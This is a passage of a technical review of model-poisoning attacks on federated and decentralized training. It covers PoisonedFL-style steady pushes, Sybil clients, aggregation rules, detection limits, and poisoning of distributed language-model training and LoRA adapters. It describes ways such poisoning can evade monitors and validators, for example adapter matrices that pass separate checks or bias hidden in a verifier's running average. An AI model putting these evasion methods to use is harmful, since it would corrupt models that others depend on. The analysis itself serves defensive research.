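Shejwalkar and colleagues excluded this case by assuming that production systems have adequate protection against Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. They argued that if someone managed to run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its checks on devices before deploying federated learning.

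The dispute is therefore mostly about registration. A service can require device attestation, in which a phone supplies cryptographic evidence that it is a real device running an unmodified app. Cao and Gong see the attacker's full control of an emulated phone as an advantage of emulators, but attestation is meant to detect this kind of tampering. An unmodified app sends only updates that it has trained. If attestation works, the attacker can still poison the training data but can't send a freely chosen vector, as the attacker must to push the model along a random direction.

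Neither the attack papers nor *Back to the Drawing Board* measured how well this protection works. The attack papers simulate their fake clients and don't register emulated phones with a running service, while *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that the protection works. Research practice has changed little. Khan and colleagues, whose 2025 review shares two authors with *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that a large population limits the attacker's share, but they still use 20% malicious clients to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

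### Would a very small share do any harm?

If the limit of 0.01% is right, a steady push should achieve very little against a robust rule. In the earlier norm-bounding example, a malicious share of one sixth moved each parameter by 0.78 over 6,000 rounds. A share of 0.01% would move it by 0.0005, half the size of the random push that made almost no difference to the networks of Sun and colleagues. Under the median, the same share would move each parameter by a total of 0.75 standard deviations of the genuine values over 6,000 rounds, less than the 1.4 or so that chance alone would add with 5,000 clients per round.

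The experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues support this. They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with the server picking 25 to 50 per round. At the shares of malicious clients they consider practical, no attack reduced accuracy under a robust rule by more than one percentage point, and in most settings this held even at 1%. They also tested for slow poisoning by running the strongest attack on each rule for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than five points.

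The attack used in the long test trains the model to increase its loss and works out a new direction each time, so that test did not involve a push in a fixed direction. The PoisonedFL experiments go no lower than 1%. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other, but nobody seems to have tested PoisonedFL at 0.1% or 0.01%.

The claim that even plain averaging is robust in production has less support. With 0.01% malicious clients, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on Purchase. For FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and colleagues report a 10-point loss in their introduction but a loss of about 2 points in their results. They also call a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system.

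These losses would probably be larger without two features of the experiment. First, with 50 clients per round and 0.01% attackers, the server selects an attacker only about once in 200 rounds, so the model may have learned a good deal before the first oversized update ruins the average. Second, the reported figure is the highest accuracy in any round, so it doesn't include any later drop. In a production system that picks 5,000 clients per round with the same share of attackers, an attacker would take part about once every two rounds, and the model would have almost no time to learn.

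Cao and Gong raise the related objection that the server might select a compromised client near the end of training, when there is no time left to recover. They argue that security depends on the worst case, even an unlikely one. An operator could answer this objection by keeping an earlier copy of the model.

### What can a server with millions of clients check?

A large population makes it hard for an attacker to control a high share of clients, but it also makes many defences impractical. For 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum must compute about 12.5 million pairwise distances per round, whereas norm bounding takes about as much computation as averaging. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that real applications used.

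Secure aggregation blocks most filters unless the protocol has a built-in check. The server still has the combined update, though, and can track how the global model changes. A steady push should make successive combined updates point in similar directions, even late in training when they would normally vary. This pattern could reveal an attack, though not which clients are behind it. But normal training also moves a model steadily, especially early on, and this check appears to be untested against PoisonedFL.

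Defences that remember each client need to see the same clients repeatedly. Behfar and Mortier prove a simple limit on this. If a client takes part in each of $T$ rounds with probability $q$, and a detector needs at least $m$ observations, then the chance of having too few is at least

$$1-\frac{qT}{m}$$

In the standard PoisonedFL experiment, the server picks a fraction $q = 0.1$ of clients per round, so a client takes part about 600 times in 6,000 rounds. If a server instead picks 5,000 of a billion phones per round, the average phone takes part 0.03 times over the same number of rounds. A detector that needs 20 observations of each client would have too few for at least 99.8% of them.

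By the same theorem, the server needs about 87 observations of one client to detect a bias of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. The attacker does not depend on any one client, because all fake clients share the same signs and any of them can keep pushing the model in the same direction.

### What does a visible attack cost the operator?

A collapse is easy to notice, and the operator can keep it from reaching users. Phones keep the model in use separate from the model in training, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. The operator can leave the old version in service and restart training from a saved copy. This limits the immediate loss to training time, but the model can't improve for long while the fake clients remain.

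It matters which saved copy is restored, because accuracy can stay level until a model is close to collapse. Suppose a steady push causes a sharp drop in accuracy in round 1,000. A copy from round 990 may still score well, but it already contains about 99% of the displacement and would soon collapse again. Going back to round 500 removes half the displacement but also loses 500 rounds of learning.

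Tracking the loss should give earlier warning, but it requires held-out data that resemble what users produce, and federated learning is largely meant to keep such data on users' phones. The server can have clients test the model, but fake clients can report false scores.

Testing each update on held-out data is less promising against a steady push. Khan and colleagues describe defences that compute the loss with and without each update and discard the updates that raise it. Near a minimum, the damage from a random push grows with the square of its length, so the first thousandth of the push does only about a millionth of the damage, far too little to measure on a small test set. The server must also see individual updates, so the method conflicts with secure aggregation.

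Published error rates don't show how much accuracy an alert operator would lose. Xie and colleagues report the error at the end of training, as if the operator never intervened. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the best accuracy in any round, which assumes that the operator always keeps the best copy of the model. The accuracy of the best model from each PoisonedFL run would be more informative, because an operator could have deployed that model.

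A weaker attack might do more lasting harm because it could go unnoticed. Real applications often lack a reliable benchmark, so the operator of a model with 80% accuracy may not know that it could have reached 85%. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a competitor could profit from such a loss. A steady push on the parameters could cause it if genuine training kept the model moderately displaced and prevented collapse.

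### Training among verified institutions

Groups of banks or hospitals that train a model together usually have at most 100 members, and all of them take part in every round. Xie and colleagues' caveat about verified institutions applies to all model-poisoning attacks, not only PoisonedFL. They leave the question of a realistic attacker to future work.

Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and call model poisoning impractical in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An intruder would also have to remain inside a bank's systems throughout training, whereas a typical data breach is short-lived.

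An intruder who did manage this would control a large share of the clients. One hostile member among ten shifts the median by about 0.14 standard deviations of the genuine values per round, more than half the shift in the standard PoisonedFL experiment. But the server receives an update from every member in every round, so defences that use data from past rounds have plenty of observations, and the operator can contact an institution whose updates look wrong.

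*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) considers hospitals that train a model together without a central server, and treats even these verified members as possible attackers. Some might copy other members' updates to get the finished model without doing any work, or vote against a rival's valid contributions. In *PoCQ*, small committees of members check the size and direction of each update and publish the figures behind every vote, so that others can repeat the calculation.

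Abed and colleagues tested this on medical images against five poisoning attacks, including random noise, A Little Is Enough and Fang, but not PoisonedFL. When the hospitals' data differed, precision (the share of flagged updates that were malicious) averaged 49% higher than with the best existing system. The copying hospital in their example wants a working model, so it would have no reason to ruin one.

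### Language models trained across untrusted machines

Some projects now train language models on computers owned by strangers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training. Two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants.

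Cheap emulators are no use here, because each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. The system also tests whether contributions are useful:

1. Participants train on assigned data for 30 steps and upload a compressed update.
2. A validator applies some of the updates to the model separately and measures how much each lowers the loss on a small batch of text.
3. It also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with that on other data. An update that helps more on the other data gets a negative score, which discourages copying.
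4. The validator keeps a ranking of participants over time and selects the contributors for each round.
5. The system scales the selected updates relative to their median length and averages them.

A random displacement contains nothing learned from the data, so it should rank below an honest update. The difference will be harder to measure late in training, when a single honest update barely lowers the loss, but the ranking can accumulate evidence over multiple rounds. Rescaling limits the length of a malicious update without changing its direction. The run had passed 3,600 rounds by its late stages, enough for a displacement to build up if malicious updates were regularly accepted.

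These are inferences from the design. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. An open run can evidently produce a good model, but we can't infer from its score how well the validator would work against a determined attacker.

Participants whose machines can't hold a whole model can each hold a few layers instead. *Agora* (2026) describes such a system for consumer hardware, in which no participant has the complete weights. An attacker who saw only a few layers would find it harder to follow the global model the way PoisonedFL does, but could still corrupt their own part of the computation.

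Splitting a model by layers also creates a new weakness, because participants pass intermediate results directly to one another without an aggregation rule in between. *Go With The Flow* (2025) warns that a malicious participant could prevent training from converging by sending random results, and calls research on this problem for large language models "non-existent". Earlier work on secure training over the internet, such as *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov et al., 2021), protects the combination of updates, not the messages between layers.

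*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks those messages with trusted verifiers placed between the layers. Each verifier compares what participants send with a running average of earlier messages. In tests with models of up to four billion parameters and up to 176 participants, the system detected most harmful attacks. It requires an honest majority at every stage, honest participants for the first and last layers, and an initial period without attackers.

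Across more than 75 attack set-ups, strong attacks were caught more often than weak ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues use a convergence analysis to argue that undetected attacks have a negligible effect on training. This claim deserves a separate test for a small bias in a fixed random direction, which their main list of attacks omits. The list does include constant messages, which are easy to recognise, and several forms of random noise. An undetected bias would also enter the running average that the verifier uses for comparison.

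### Fine-tuning with adapters

Adapting an existing language model takes far less computing power than training one, so more people could take part, and more could attack. The usual economy measure is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an inner dimension of 8, clients train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

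*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) reports that $A$ and $B$ can pass a server's checks when inspected separately and still combine into a harmful change. The experiments covered GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA models with up to 33 billion parameters. The attack steers the combined update towards a malicious target, so the results do not show what a random direction would do.

A steady random push might build up faster in an adapter than in ordinary weights. If every entry of $A$ and $B$ moves by $b$ per round in a fixed direction, both matrices are displaced by $Tb$ after $T$ rounds, and their product contains a term that grows with $T^2b^2$, so doubling the number of rounds would quadruple that term. But fine-tuning is usually short, genuine clients' updates would counteract the push, and larger language models tolerate more random noise. Nobody appears to have measured whether these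 factors outweigh the faster buildup.

Other fine-tuning experiments cover different attacks. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model among untrusted participants and reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks by 68%. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning under untargeted poisoning, but the poisoning consists of randomly flipping a fixed share of the training labels. This form of data poisoning gives the attacker much less control over the update than PoisonedFL does.

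Adapters make recovery easier because the original weights stay frozen during fine-tuning. An operator who finds that the adapter is ruined can delete it and still have the original model.
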